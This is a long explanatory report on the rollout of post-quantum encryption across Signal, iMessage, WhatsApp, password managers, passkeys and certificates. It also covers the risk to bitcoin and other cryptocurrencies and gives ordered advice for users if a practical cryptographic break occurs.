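The keys can change without a reply from Bob as long as his phone is online, because it sends encrypted delivery receipts that can complete the exchange.

### Signal's two upgrades

Signal's 2023 upgrade, PQXDH, works much like the first step of PQ3. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) specifies that Bob leaves public keys on Signal's server so that Alice can start a chat while he is offline. Her phone does several elliptic-curve calculations with his keys, wraps another secret with his Kyber key, and combines all the results. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Signal told users that it was "augmenting our existing cryptosystems" instead of replacing them. OODA Loop noted at the time that both people needed an updated app.

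This protected a chat against someone who only recorded it, but not fully against the thief in the example, because Signal still renewed its keys with elliptic curves alone. With a quantum computer, the thief could have read everything from message 101 until the session ended. Connell and Schmidt write that Signal sessions can last for years.

Apple emphasized this difference in 2024. On its own scale, it put Signal at level 2 and iMessage alone at level 3, which is for apps that also renew their keys with post-quantum methods. That ranking is now out of date, because in October 2025 Signal began rolling out the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet, which produces ML-KEM secrets throughout a chat. For every message, the app mixes a key from this ratchet with one from its older system, so an attacker has to break both.

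Signal also sends its large keys differently from Apple. Connell and Schmidt considered sending a whole key with every fiftieth message or once a week, which is close to what Apple does. They worried that someone controlling the network could drop the messages that were a kilobyte larger than the others, so that the keys never changed. Signal therefore cuts each key into 32-byte pieces and adds one to each message. It uses an erasure code, which creates extra pieces so that any 37 are enough to rebuild a 37-piece key. To stop the keys from changing, an attacker would have to block nearly all messages, and the users would notice.

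Apple's approach is simpler, and the attack it leaves open is hard to carry out. The attacker would have to steal a phone's keys, control its connection long enough to keep dropping particular messages, and later obtain a quantum computer. A few people, such as dissidents on a network run by a hostile government, might face an attacker willing to try that.

Sending a key in small pieces is slow. If Alice sent all 37 pieces of her key before Bob started on the 34 pieces of his answer, two people taking turns would need about 142 messages to agree on one new secret. Signal found that Bob can prepare most of his answer from 64 bytes of information about Alice's key. She sends those first, and then the two phones send most of their pieces at the same time, which lowers the estimate to about 84 messages.

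Signal could have exchanged keys even faster by having Alice send her next key before Bob had answered the last one. Its engineers simulated this and found that it usually made chats less safe, because Alice's phone would have to store the private keys for several future secrets, and a thief who broke in once would get all of them.

### What these protections leave out

Updates cannot protect traffic that someone has already recorded. A Safari session recorded in 2024, for example, used only an elliptic-curve key exchange, so a future quantum computer could read it even if the user later installed iOS 26. Users should assume the same of any recorded traffic from before the dates in the table above.

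An updated app may also still have old chats that lack Signal's new ratchet, because Signal adds it only when a session begins. Both phones must support the ratchet. If one does not, the chat continues without it so that messages still arrive. The two apps decide whether to use the ratchet in their first exchange, and they authenticate its data so that an outsider cannot remove it unnoticed. Once all its apps support the ratchet, Signal plans to require it and retire the older sessions. Until then, chats with long-standing contacts may have less protection than newer chats.

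iMessage has a similar weak point in old devices. It encrypts a message separately for each device that the recipient owns. If Bob has a new iPhone and a ten-year-old iPad that cannot run iPadOS 17.4, the copy for the iPad presumably has only the older protection, and an eavesdropper needs just one readable copy.

Web protection ends at the first server. An email may travel from a phone to the sender's provider over a hybrid connection, then to the recipient's provider over an ordinary one. The TROOPERS slides divide traffic on the delivery network Akamai into three parts: from the visitor to Akamai, between Akamai's machines, and from Akamai to the website's server. Each part needs its own upgrade. Files stored on the device are less of a concern. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Tahoe extends quantum-secure encryption* (2025) reports that experts still consider FileVault, which encrypts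 a Mac's disk, robust because it does not depend on public-key methods in the way a connection does.

Nearly all these products still check identity with pre-quantum signatures. According to Apple's security documentation, Apple devices expect a website's certificate to use an RSA key of at least 2,048 bits or an elliptic-curve key of at least 256 bits. PQ3 signs every message with an elliptic-curve key, and Kret and Schmidt acknowledge that PQXDH also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography for the two people to authenticate each other.

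Apple defends this choice with the usual argument that nobody can forge a signature retroactively. It also wrote in 2024 that a quantum computer able to forge one was probably many years away. Since then, Google and Oratomic have sharply lowered their estimates of how large such a computer must be. Apple has signed the joint call but has not given a date for moving its own signatures to post-quantum cryptography.

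### Why the lattice papers did not undo them

All these products use ML-KEM or its predecessor Kyber, the structured-lattice design that the lattice papers are about. They remain safe because, as CIRG found, the new attack is far too slow to use against ML-KEM. The elliptic-curve half of each hybrid adds no protection against this attack, since a quantum computer large enough to run it could also break the curve.

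The vendors' mathematical proofs also remain valid. In an Apple-funded study, *Security analysis of the iMessage PQ3 protocol*, Stebila (2024) showed that PQ3's keys are secure as long as either the elliptic-curve problem is hard or Kyber is secure. A team at ETH Zürich checked the design by a different method, and Signal reruns proofs about its code whenever a developer changes it. This work rules out many mistakes in how the apps combine their keys, but it cannot show that the lattice problem underlying ML-KEM is hard, which is the question the lattice papers bear on.

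Some design choices happen to suit the new findings. CIRG recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and iMessage already uses the largest version of Kyber, with four blocks, to start a chat. An eavesdropper who has not stolen any keys must break that version first, because every later key depends on it. Web browsers use the middle size, with three blocks. They could move to the largest, which would add several hundred bytes in each direction, but the present attack does not make the change urgent.

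Anthropic and OpenAI have said that the separate, undisclosed weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so the ML-KEM half of a hybrid should hold whichever older methods turn out to be affected. The companies gave no such assurance about the old signatures.

If someone found a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM, vendors could replace it the same way they introduced it. Signal designed its negotiation so that chats can later move to a successor, and browsers and servers already choose from a list of methods each time they connect. The replacement would protect only new traffic, and anyone with a quantum computer able to run the attack could read conversations already recorded under today's hybrids.

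## Protections that still waited on vendors

Implicator's guide also named three things that vendors had yet to upgrade: WhatsApp, the key wrapping in password managers, and passkeys, which let people sign in with a digital signature instead of a password. The list was mostly right when it came out on 30 November, but the password manager 1Password had been offering post-quantum passkeys for about six weeks. Upgrades to signatures that users never see, such as those on website certificates and software updates, are also behind.

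### WhatsApp

WhatsApp uses the Signal Protocol. Connell and Schmidt recount that several major messaging products adopted the protocol after its publication in 2013. The original version relies on elliptic curves both to start a chat and to renew its keys. Signal has since upgraded both steps in its own app, but Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has to make the change there. On the scale Apple published in 2024, an app with the original kind of encryption is at level 1, one step above apps that don't encrypt messages end to end by default.

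Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* explains that this encryption stops Meta from mining chats for advertising or AI training and keeps police from getting the messages through Meta. Someone who had recorded the encrypted messages and could break elliptic curves would be able to read them. Recording them is the hard part for most attackers, but an intelligence service that taps network cables or an intruder on Meta's servers could do it. Most people's chats are unlikely to interest either of them ten years later, but a journalist's or a dissident's might.

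Meta (2026) described its migration in April without giving a date for WhatsApp. Meta gives top priority to applications whose key exchange a quantum computer could break, because attackers can record the traffic now. By that rule, WhatsApp's messages should be among the first to be protected. Meta had begun to protect its internal traffic and credited several WhatsApp engineers with helping the migration, so some work is probably under way. But Meta was not among the eight companies that signed the joint call on 2 December. WhatsApp's last large security update, in August, brought a stronger two-step verification password, more information about unknown callers and new passkey options, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches three new account security updates* (2026). These make it harder to steal an account but do not change how the app encrypts messages.

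Meta doesn't need to wait for a standard, because ML-KEM became one in 2024 and Signal has published its designs. Storage is not a serious obstacle either. The Kyber key that Signal uses to start a chat is 1,568 bytes, so one for each of WhatsApp's roughly three billion users would fit on a single 5-terabyte hard drive. The slow part is more likely to be testing the change on old phones, linked computers and group chats without losing anyone's messages.

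Backups may take longer to upgrade. WhatsApp lets users protect a chat backup with a password, and its servers use an oblivious pseudorandom function to help turn the password into an encryption key without learning the password. Meta writes that efficient post-quantum versions of these functions do not exist yet, so engineers can only partly upgrade systems that depend on them. Users can avoid this problem by choosing a 64-digit key instead of a password.

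Users can't turn on a setting to protect the messages themselves. They can move a sensitive conversation to Signal or iMessage if both people have recent versions, but this doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

### Key wrapping in password managers

A password manager encrypts the user's vault with an AES key, then encrypts ("wraps") that key with a second key. If the second key comes only from the user's password, a quantum computer is of little help to a thief, and the strength of the password matters far more.

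Sharing is usually the reason a password manager uses public-key cryptography. Suppose Alice wants to share a vault with Bob without telling him her password. Her app wraps the vault's key with Bob's RSA public key, and only Bob's private key can unwrap it. The company keeps the wrapped key on its server next to the encrypted vault. A thief who copied both and could break RSA could unwrap the key and read every password in the vault, however strong Alice's and Bob's own passwords were. In 2022, intruders did copy backups of customers' vaults from the password manager LastPass.

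An attacker could also get the vault by recording it as it travels between the app and the server, and 1Password has now protected that route. In March it turned on hybrid key agreement for people who open their vaults in a browser (Martin, 2026, *A first step toward post-quantum security*), and in September it did the same for its own apps. *How we deployed post-quantum TLS without any code changes* (Martin, 2026) explains the six-month gap. Chrome and Firefox already offered the hybrid, so 1Password only had to change a policy on its servers, but its own apps used a cryptographic library that did not offer it. Engineers switched to another library by changing one line in a configuration file, though they still had to list every type of connection, test each platform and release the change gradually.

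None of this upgrades the wrapped keys on the server. *What the NSA’s post-quantum guidance means for 1Password customers* (Blacker and Martin, 2026) says the company aims to finish its whole migration in 2027, but neither it nor the two earlier posts mention key wrapping. Implicator's criticism may therefore still apply to 1Password, but only if a thief copies stored vaults. An eavesdropper who records traffic from an up-to-date app today would have to break the hybrid before reaching the wrapped key.

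1Password is also preparing for better attacks on the older half of its hybrids. Common elliptic curves such as P-256 have 128 bits of security, meaning that the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Where possible, the company plans to use curves with at least 192 bits, such as P-384. If a new method made attacks about 2⁶⁰ (a billion billion) times faster, P-256 would have 68 bits of security left, which a well-funded attacker might be able to break, while P-384 would still have 132. Protection against quantum computers still has to come from the post-quantum half.

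Users can't change how their password manager wraps keys. Blacker and Martin tell customers to keep the app updated, and say they don't need to change their account password or turn anything on. A password is useless to a thief once its owner replaces it, so a vault stolen in 2026 might contain few working passwords by 2036, though its passport numbers and private notes could still be useful.

### Passkeys

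When someone creates a passkey for a website, their device makes a new pair of keys and sends the site the public one. To sign in, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature. Belfiore (2026) points out in *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques* ("1Password makes its passkeys ready for post-quantum attacks") that the site never holds a secret that thieves could steal in a data leak. Most passkeys use the P-256 elliptic curve.

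A practical break of elliptic curves would remove this advantage. An attacker could calculate the private keys from a leaked list of public ones and sign in as their owners, so a list that is harmless today would be as dangerous as a list of passwords. An account broken into in 2036 may still contain ten years of email, which makes replacing passkeys somewhat more urgent than the usual argument about signatures suggests, namely that they can wait because nobody can forge them retroactively. Users are protected if they replace the passkey and the site rejects the old one before the break.

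According to Belfiore, 1Password has supported passkeys that use ML-DSA since version 8.12.44, and hopes this will encourage websites to adopt them. Until a site does, its users have to keep using the older kind. Users also can't convert their existing passkeys. Blacker and Martin write that 1Password is contributing to future specifications that would make the upgrade easier. Without such specifications, users would have to create a new passkey on every site. That would be a huge job, since *Singapore expands Singpass passkeys to Android users* (Liang, 2026) reports that global passkey adoption had passed five billion by September. More than a billion WhatsApp users alone have added one.

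*Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) lists attestation, certificates, secure channels and hardware limits as problems beyond replacing the signature algorithm. Attestation is a manufacturer's signed statement about the kind of device that holds a passkey, and a bank might require one before accepting the passkey. If a forger could fake that statement, the bank could not tell whether the key was in a secure chip or in malware, even if the passkey's own signature was strong. The secure channel protects what a computer sends to a separate security key, including the security key's PIN, and it also uses elliptic curves.

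Security keys are small devices with little memory, and owners may have to buy new ones. Yubico's *PQC Beta Program* lets organisations start testing, and aims to help them modernise in steps and protect what they have already bought. But Yubico does not allow firmware updates after a YubiKey leaves the factory, so a key that lacks ML-DSA today will never have it.

Blacker and Martin say that customers don't need to replace their passkeys in response to the NSA's warning. Going back to passwords would make accounts less safe, because criminals already trick people into typing passwords into fake websites every day, and passkeys prevent this.

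### Certificates, updates and start-up checks

Devices check many other signatures without showing them to the user, including those on website certificates and software updates. Forging an update signature may be more valuable to an attacker than forging a certificate, because one key can cover millions of devices and malicious code stays on the device after the connection ends.

A third check happens when a device starts. The manufacturer stores a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. The chip uses it to check the signature on the first small program, which then checks the next program, and so on until the operating system is running. Someone who could forge the first signature could run their own code beneath the operating system, where antivirus software might not find it and reinstalling the system might not remove it. They would still need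 a way to put the code on the device, such as physical access or another security flaw.

Manufacturers can already use hash-based signatures for updates and start-up programs. The NSA has recommended two, LMS and XMSS, for signing software since 2022. Each signing key contains many one-time keys, and using one twice can allow a forgery, so the signer must keep an exact count. This is practical for a manufacturer that signs a few updates a month from one well-guarded machine, but too risky for a web server that signs thousands of connections a second and that an engineer might restore from yesterday's backup, resetting the count.

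A phone maker can use an update with an old signature to deliver the new key and make the phone reject old signatures from then on, but only while nobody can forge the old kind. Suppose the maker sends such an update in 2028 and someone breaks elliptic curves in 2035. A phone that installed the update in 2028 will reject a forged one, but a phone that sat unused in a drawer until then will accept it because it can't distinguish the forgery from a real update.

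### Why signatures take longer to replace

In October, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found that post-quantum key exchange was shipping while post-quantum signatures lagged (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). This is consistent with the upgraded browsers and messaging apps, nearly all of which still use older signatures. The federal deadlines for signatures come only a year after those for key exchange, which leaves little time to catch up.

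Size is one reason. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard, takes 2,420, almost 38 times as much. Public keys grow from 64 bytes to 1,312. The five or so signatures in an ordinary web connection are:

- one by the website on the current conversation;
- one by a certificate authority on the website's certificate;
- one by a more senior authority on the first authority's certificate;
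- two by public logs that record the certificate, so that its owner can notice a forgery.

The connection also carries two public keys, the website's and the first authority's. The five signatures and two keys take 448 bytes with elliptic curves and 14,724 with ML-DSA-44. A server usually sends up to ten packets, or about 14,600 bytes, and then waits for the browser to confirm that they arrived. The ML-DSA version exceeds this limit even before counting the names and dates in the certificates, so the server has to wait for that confirmation before sending the rest. Between London and Sydney this adds roughly a quarter of a second to each new connection, whereas the extra bytes for ML-KEM add almost nothing.

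The Merkle Tree Certificates that Cloudflare plans to use would remove most of the extra data, leaving only the website's own signature and public key and a short proof that its record is in the authority's log. For a log of a million records, these total 2,420 + 1,312 + 640 = 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the size and well within ten packets. The proof depends only on a hash function, which quantum computers do not significantly weaken. The method suits browsers because they can regularly download the string that represents the whole log. It suits start-up checks much less well because a device makes them before it connects to anything.

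Signatures also need agreement from more organisations. A browser maker and a website can introduce a new key exchange between themselves, but a new kind of certificate depends on all the outside organisations that Cloudflare also has to wait for. Meta wrote in April that post-quantum certificates and the systems around them still needed considerable work, and called removing this obstacle "of utmost importance" because most of its products rely on TLS. According to Blacker and Martin, the web still had no publicly trusted post-quantum certificate authority on 4 December. They consider Merkle Tree Certificates the right approach and will adopt them once 1Password's suppliers have versions ready that work together.

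### Where each delay comes from

Some protections have no finished standard, some have a standard that no product uses yet, and some are in products that people have not installed. SSH, the method for logging in to remote machines, shows how long these stages can take. The IETF published a standard for its hybrid key exchange in August 2026. OpenSSH turned on hybrid signatures in October. 1Password, which stores SSH keys for its customers, aims to support those signatures by the end of March 2027. Customers will then have to update the app and create new keys.

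| Protection | What was missing in early December 2026 | Who has to act next | What a user can do meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp messages | A product | Meta | Use Signal or iMessage for sensitive chats |
| Wrapped keys for shared vaults | A product, as far as 1Password has announced | The password manager | Keep the app updated |
| New passkeys | Websites that accept ML-DSA | Websites and makers of security keys | Keep using existing passkeys |
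| Upgrades for existing passkeys | A standard | Standards bodies | Nothing yet |
| Website certificates | A finished standard and a trusted authority | The IETF, certificate authorities and browser makers | Keep the browser updated |
| Software updates and start-up checks | Products, in many cases | Device makers | Install updates while they last |

Putting more pressure on users would do little for most of the protections in these rows. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy also want the urgent push to come from industry. Users can fully solve the problem only when the new version is already available, as with the September version of 1Password's apps.

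A company can also shorten the wait by building the new method into a product before it is ready to switch it on. Meta calls a system "PQ-Ready" when engineers have built the post-quantum version but haven't enabled it because of cost or other priorities. As Meta acknowledges, this protects nobody yet, but it lets the company react faster if the threat suddenly grows. Meta also recommends that tools warn engineers who try to create new keys of the old kind, so that a company doesn't add to its backlog while clearing it.

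### Devices that cannot change

Waiting for vendors will not help some equipment. Meta gives higher priority to signature checks that are hard to patch because the public key is part of the hardware than to those a software update can fix. Equipment that takes years to develop and then stays in use for years is the greatest concern.

A phone that no longer gets system updates keeps its old signature checks, even if its browser can still update. It may also be unable to open websites that drop their older certificates. Something similar happened when a widely used root certificate expired on 30 September 2021, and some older devices that had never received the replacement could no longer connect to sites that depended on it. Many sites will probably keep their older certificates for as long as they can to avoid cutting off customers with these phones, which leaves everyone else open to the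 downgrade attack.

When a phone connects to a bank through an old home router, the hybrid encryption runs from the phone to the bank's server, and the router only passes the encrypted data along. Replacing the router would not make that connection any more resistant to quantum computers. The danger is forged firmware, which could let an attacker see which services the household uses, send its devices to fake websites, or attack a camera or printer with weak protection of its own.

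If the key is in the firmware, the manufacturer can prevent this by replacing the key in one more update, provided it still exists and still supports the model. If the key is permanently in the chip, the manufacturer can switch to a new one only if the designers left room for a second key. Most owners cannot find out which they have, but they can check whether the model still gets updates. In the United Kingdom, manufacturers have had to state a minimum support period for connected products since April 2024.

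A router that no longer gets updates is worth replacing anyway, because criminals can already exploit its software bugs without breaking any cryptography. The December news is not a reason to replace one that still gets updates. It makes more sense to ask about post-quantum update signatures when buying a new device, particularly one that people keep for 15 years, such as a heating controller or a car.

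## Cryptocurrency holders and exchanges

The slow replacement of signatures matters most to cryptocurrency holders, because only a signature protects their money. Bitcoin lost almost a third of its value between Tuesday 1 December and Saturday 5 December, after the US government warned of undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography. The price had barely moved when the lattice papers came out.

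### Why holders have more to fear than bank customers

Thousands of computers, called nodes, keep matching copies of Bitcoin's public ledger. Each entry assigns coins to a public key or to a hash of one. The owner spends them by signing a payment with the matching private key, using an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and the nodes accept any payment with a valid signature. They don't check a name or password, so anyone who can calculate the private key can spend the coins.

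The Jerusalem Post's *Bitcoin falls near $50,000 as AI, quantum threaten cryptocurrency's encryption* points out that blockchain transactions cannot be reversed. A bank that receives a forged payment order, by contrast, can delay it, phone the customer and try to recover the money. An exchange can freeze stolen coins that reach an account it runs, but no company can take coins out of a thief's own wallet.

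Bitcoin is also harder to upgrade. Cloudflare can change its own servers when it likes, but Bitcoin's users have to agree on a new kind of signature and then move their coins to it one by one. The network's last upgrade, five years ago, took three years, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which promotes bitcoin to activists living under dictatorships, says in *The Quantum Threat to Bitcoin* that this is a political and social problem because users are so divided.

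### Which coins are exposed

A quantum attacker needs the public key to calculate the private one. Some bitcoin addresses contain the public key itself, while others contain only its hash, which a quantum computer could not feasibly reverse. The owner of a hashed address reveals the key when spending from it, because nodes use the key to check the signature. Any coins that remain at that address, or arrive later, are then as exposed as coins at an address that contains the key.

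| Where the coins are | Public key | When a quantum attacker could steal them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many of the earliest bitcoin, from 2009 and 2010 | Visible | At any time |
| Taproot addresses, which begin with "bc1p" | Visible | At any time |
| A hashed bitcoin address that the owner has already spent from | Visible | At any time |
| A hashed bitcoin address that the owner has never spent from | Hidden | Only while a payment is waiting for confirmation |
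| An ordinary Ethereum account that has sent a payment | Visible | At any time |

Cryptopolitan, citing TheStreet, reports estimates that about 6.7 million bitcoin, a third of all those in existence, have visible public keys. It values them at nearly $600 billion, which assumes a price of about $90,000 each. At $43,000, roughly the price on 5 December, they would be worth less than $290 billion. Owners who still have their private keys can move these coins to a new hashed address, but nobody can move coins whose owners have died or lost their keys.

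Hidden keys protect coins less well against a fast quantum computer than against a slow one. COIN360 cites Google's March estimate that a quantum computer could crack a bitcoin transaction in about nine minutes. The network confirms a new block of payments every ten minutes on average, but at irregular intervals. The chance of waiting more than *t* minutes for the next block is e^(−*t*/10), or 41 percent for nine minutes. In those cases an attacker could calculate the key and offer a competing payment with a higher fee before the real one goes through. If the attack took an hour, the chance would drop to about 0.2 percent.

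Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, which is too fast for a nine-minute attack on a waiting payment. But its users normally keep one account for years, so after their first payment an attacker could take as long as necessary.

### The response to the lattice papers

Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses lattices for its payment signatures. Coinbase, a large American exchange, made this point in a blog post on 1 December, writing that the result "does not break Bitcoin or Ethereum" and does not target the hash-based signatures that developers are considering for later upgrades (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). Kobeissi, who had obtained an early copy of the result, also thought the deployed versions of both networks were unaffected.

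Coinbase was more cautious about the future. It said the result needed independent review, as Chae (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 연구 공개가 두 번 밀린 사연* ("How Anthropic's research release was postponed twice"). It also noted that people come to trust a cryptographic scheme after years of attempts to break it, and that AI could shorten this period considerably. This could help a network choose a replacement scheme sooner, although the replacement could also fail sooner.

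The papers affect Ethereum's plans more than its present signatures. Its developers have drafted proposals that would let accounts use ML-DSA or Falcon (the design behind FN-DSA), both of which rely on structured lattices. Ethereum Foundation researchers have concentrated on hash-based signatures for validators, the participants who vote on new blocks. A practical break of structured lattices would therefore rule out the lattice schemes but leave Ethereum with the hash-based ones.

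Justin Drake, one of those researchers, said that the estimated running time of Claude's attack had dropped from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, according to Chae. The drop supports CIRG's expectation that such algorithms improve as researchers study them. Even so, the attack would have to become another 2⁸⁷² times faster to reach 2¹²⁸ steps, which cryptographers already consider too many to carry out.

Traders soon lost interest in the papers. Bitcoin fell overnight to $57,800 and then rose back above $60,000, according to CoinLab's *Anthropic lattice paper fades as BTC reclaims $60,000, ZEC +10%* (2026).

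### The price from 1 to 5 December

Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on Tuesday, the day before the government's warning. It was still near $59,500 on Thursday morning, according to VPNLab's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* (2026). It then fell to a low of $50,926 that day, according to Coin Metrics data cited in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Landymore put Thursday's fall at nearly 12 percent, while BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) put it at almost 14 percent. They probably checked the price at different times.

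Most reports infer that the NSA's warning caused this fall. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment company CoinShares, called this his "reading" of the selling. *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (Crypto With Block, 2026) relays CoinDesk's view that the warning was one main cause, alongside renewed talk of higher US interest rates and movements of coins from wallets dating back to Bitcoin's first years. The agencies had published their warning by Wednesday afternoon in the United States, hours before the price collapsed. The joint call and the first alarming posts by Cloudflare's chief executive came late that evening, so they may have frightened traders more than the warning did.

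Bitcoin fell to $49,581 at about 18:35 GMT on Friday 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026). About 80 minutes later, based on the timestamp in his post's ID, the investor Martin Shkreli wrote on X that OpenAI had told US intelligence agencies of a proof that P = BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including the ones that protect bitcoin. Shares in the quantum-computer makers IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave each fell by more than 10 percent, because the proof would have removed their machines' main advantage.

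The rumour was false. OpenAI's Dan Roberts and Mark Chen denied it that evening, and Chen asked people not to let it distract them from the government's advice. Bitcoin kept falling, dropping from about $47,500 to below $42,000 in half an hour during the night. Early on Saturday it reached $40,906.74, its lowest price since January 2024. Shkreli's post may have contributed to the night's losses, but it cannot explain the earlier fall below $50,000.

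Much of the selling came from traders betting on the price rather than people selling coins they held. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026) cites a CoinDesk count of about $8.3 billion in net futures selling since Thursday morning, compared with $349 million in the spot market, where people trade actual bitcoin. Futures traders often borrow. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the full $1,000 if the price falls 10 percent. The exchange then closes the position by selling, which pushes the price down further. A half-hour crash like this is therefore poor evidence of what holders think about cryptography.

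The price move most clearly linked to an event came later on Saturday, when Anthropic and OpenAI said the undisclosed weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, according to Bitcoin Magazine, as cited in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). It was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which was holders' main question.

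Bitcoin was already falling before the warning. On 4 November it was worth about twice Saturday's low, and it lost more in the four weeks before the warning than in the days after it. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, dates the decline to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October. Investors were also leaving risky assets because of expected interest rate rises and falling AI shares. These pressures don't explain why some smaller coins rose while bitcoin fell. On Friday Reuters reported 24-hour gains of around 30 percent for Zcash, which had post-quantum products in development, and nearly 40 percent for Quantus, which is marketed as quantum-safe. Traders were evidently distinguishing between coins by their cryptography, or at least by how it was marketed.

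### What exchanges told holders

The companies that trade and store cryptocurrency mostly told their customers to stay calm. Inquisitr reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, welcomed some urgency but saw no immediate danger to his exchange or to cryptocurrency in general. Ouriel Ohayon of the trading platform eToro thought the market was overreacting. These companies all earn money when customers keep trading, and nothing suggests they had seen the undisclosed findings. But their advice matches that of the British and American agencies, which had been briefed.

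Cameron Winklevoss, a co-founder of the exchange Gemini, wrote that the curve people were worried about was P-256, while Bitcoin uses a different curve, secp256k1. This is correct but not very reassuring, because Shor's algorithm would break both curves and outsiders don't know which methods the undisclosed weaknesses affect.

Stone (2026), in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*, told holders they had nothing to do that day. This was sensible for most people, since no post-quantum bitcoin address exists to move to, and people who hurry a transfer can permanently lose coins by sending them to the wrong address. Holders can still keep their keys hidden for as long as possible by using a new address for each payment they receive, which many wallets do automatically, and by not leaving large savings at an address they have already spent from. Customers who leave their coins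 with an exchange depend on it to take these precautions.

### Proposals for new signatures

Coinbase published its priorities for Bitcoin on 13 October, weeks before the papers. Faridi (2026), in *Coinbase Shares Technical Priorities For Bitcoin (BTC) Post- Quantum Computing Transition*, reports that the company wanted new signature schemes and a gradual movement of funds, and expected each to take several years. Coinbase stores roughly 5 percent of all bitcoin for its customers, so its own transfers would be a large part of the work.

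The best-known proposal is BIP-360. The Quantum Insider's *Coinbase CEO Addresses ‘Quantum Threat’ to Cryptocurrencies* (2026) described it in April as a way to introduce hash-based Winternitz signatures, and reported that developers were testing a model that uses two signatures during the changeover. This account seems to merge two steps, because the version of BIP-360 that entered Bitcoin's official list of proposals in February defines a new type of address that keeps the public key hidden and leaves the choice of post-quantum signatures to later proposals.

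A Winternitz signature relies only on a hash function. In a common version, the signer starts with 67 secret strings and hashes each one 15 times to form the public key. To sign, the signer turns the payment into 64 digits between 0 and 15, adds three check digits, and hashes each secret string as many times as its digit indicates. Anyone can finish the remaining hashes and compare the results with the public key. A forger could raise a payment digit by hashing once more, but would then have to lower a check digit, which would require reversing a hash, and nobody can do that. As with the one-time keys in LMS and XMSS, each key must sign only once, because a second signature reveals more of the intermediate strings. The scheme suits bitcoin users who take a new address for every payment, but would be dangerous for those who reuse one.

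Space is a further problem, and crypto.news warns that signatures 38 times larger would affect every node, wallet and exchange because Bitcoin strictly limits the size of its blocks. The number of payments per block would fall by less than a factor of 38, since the limit counts each byte of signature data as a quarter of a byte. A block can hold about 7,000 simple payments today, and would hold a little under 1,000 with the smallest ML-DSA signatures and keys if the rules stayed the same. Users would have to pay higher fees, accept larger blocks or make more of their payments outside the main ledger.

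The network must also decide what to do about coins that nobody moves. In a paper summarised in UCSB's *No quantum threat yet, but crypto must prepare now*, Coinbase's advisory board says that each network will have to freeze such coins, revoke them or leave them open to theft, and should announce its choice early. Freezing would take money from people who did nothing wrong, such as a prisoner who could not reach a wallet in time. Leaving the coins alone would let whoever first built a large enough quantum computer take them and flood the market. A freeze announced many years ahead seems less harmful because it gives living owners time to act, but it breaks Bitcoin's promise that nobody can take away a holder's coins.

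UCSB's summary says that Bitcoin's community had not committed to a full upgrade plan. Other networks are further along. Ripple has a four-phase plan to finish by 2028, the Ethereum Foundation has a dedicated team, and Solana and Zcash sped up their work after the warning. Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered expects Bitcoin's share of the cryptocurrency market to shrink until investors believe it has dealt with the problem. He halved his 2027 price forecast to $100,000. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, expects the Bitcoin community to act more urgently than usual. If Bitcoin's next upgrade took as long as its last one, a change that began in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2029, and holders could not start moving their coins until then.

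## What users were told to do first if a practical break came

Bitcoin holders had no safer kind of address to move their coins to, but owners of phones and laptops could take several useful steps. Most of the week's consumer advice dealt with the present, when nobody had reported an attack on real users' encryption. In its 30 November guide, Implicator also told readers what to do if that changed.

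### The order of the steps

Implicator put the emergency steps in this order:

1. Confirm the alert through a channel you already trust.
2. Install updates.
3. Change the secrets that crossed the broken channel, and the password of any account that reused them.

Changing passwords is the last step, because until the encryption is fixed, a new password travels over the same weak connection that exposed the old one. Many people would do it first, since companies usually tell customers to change their passwords after a data breach. That works in an ordinary breach, where a thief has copied passwords from the company's computers but customers can still send a new one safely.

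Suppose researchers announce a practical attack on Monday and a bank upgrades its servers on Thursday. If a customer changes her password on Tuesday, an eavesdropper can read the new one too, and she may become less careful because she thinks she has dealt with the problem. If she waits until Friday and updates her phone before changing the password, the eavesdropper can't read it.

There are exceptions to this order. A thief who got her old password from an earlier recording may not be watching on Tuesday, so changing it before the upgrade could lock him out. The early change does no harm if she changes the password again after the upgrade. If she sees a payment she didn't make, she should phone the bank at once and ask it to block the account, which stops the thief without her having to send a new password.

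The first step is to confirm the break, because the alarm may be false. Someone who tried to confirm the RSA rumour on 29 November would have found that no vendor or agency backed it, and could have avoided spending the weekend changing passwords. Knodel advises journalists and policymakers to rely on independent cryptographers, standards bodies and established channels for disclosing flaws. Most phone owners won't read those sources directly, but they can check whether their bank or phone maker has posted a notice.

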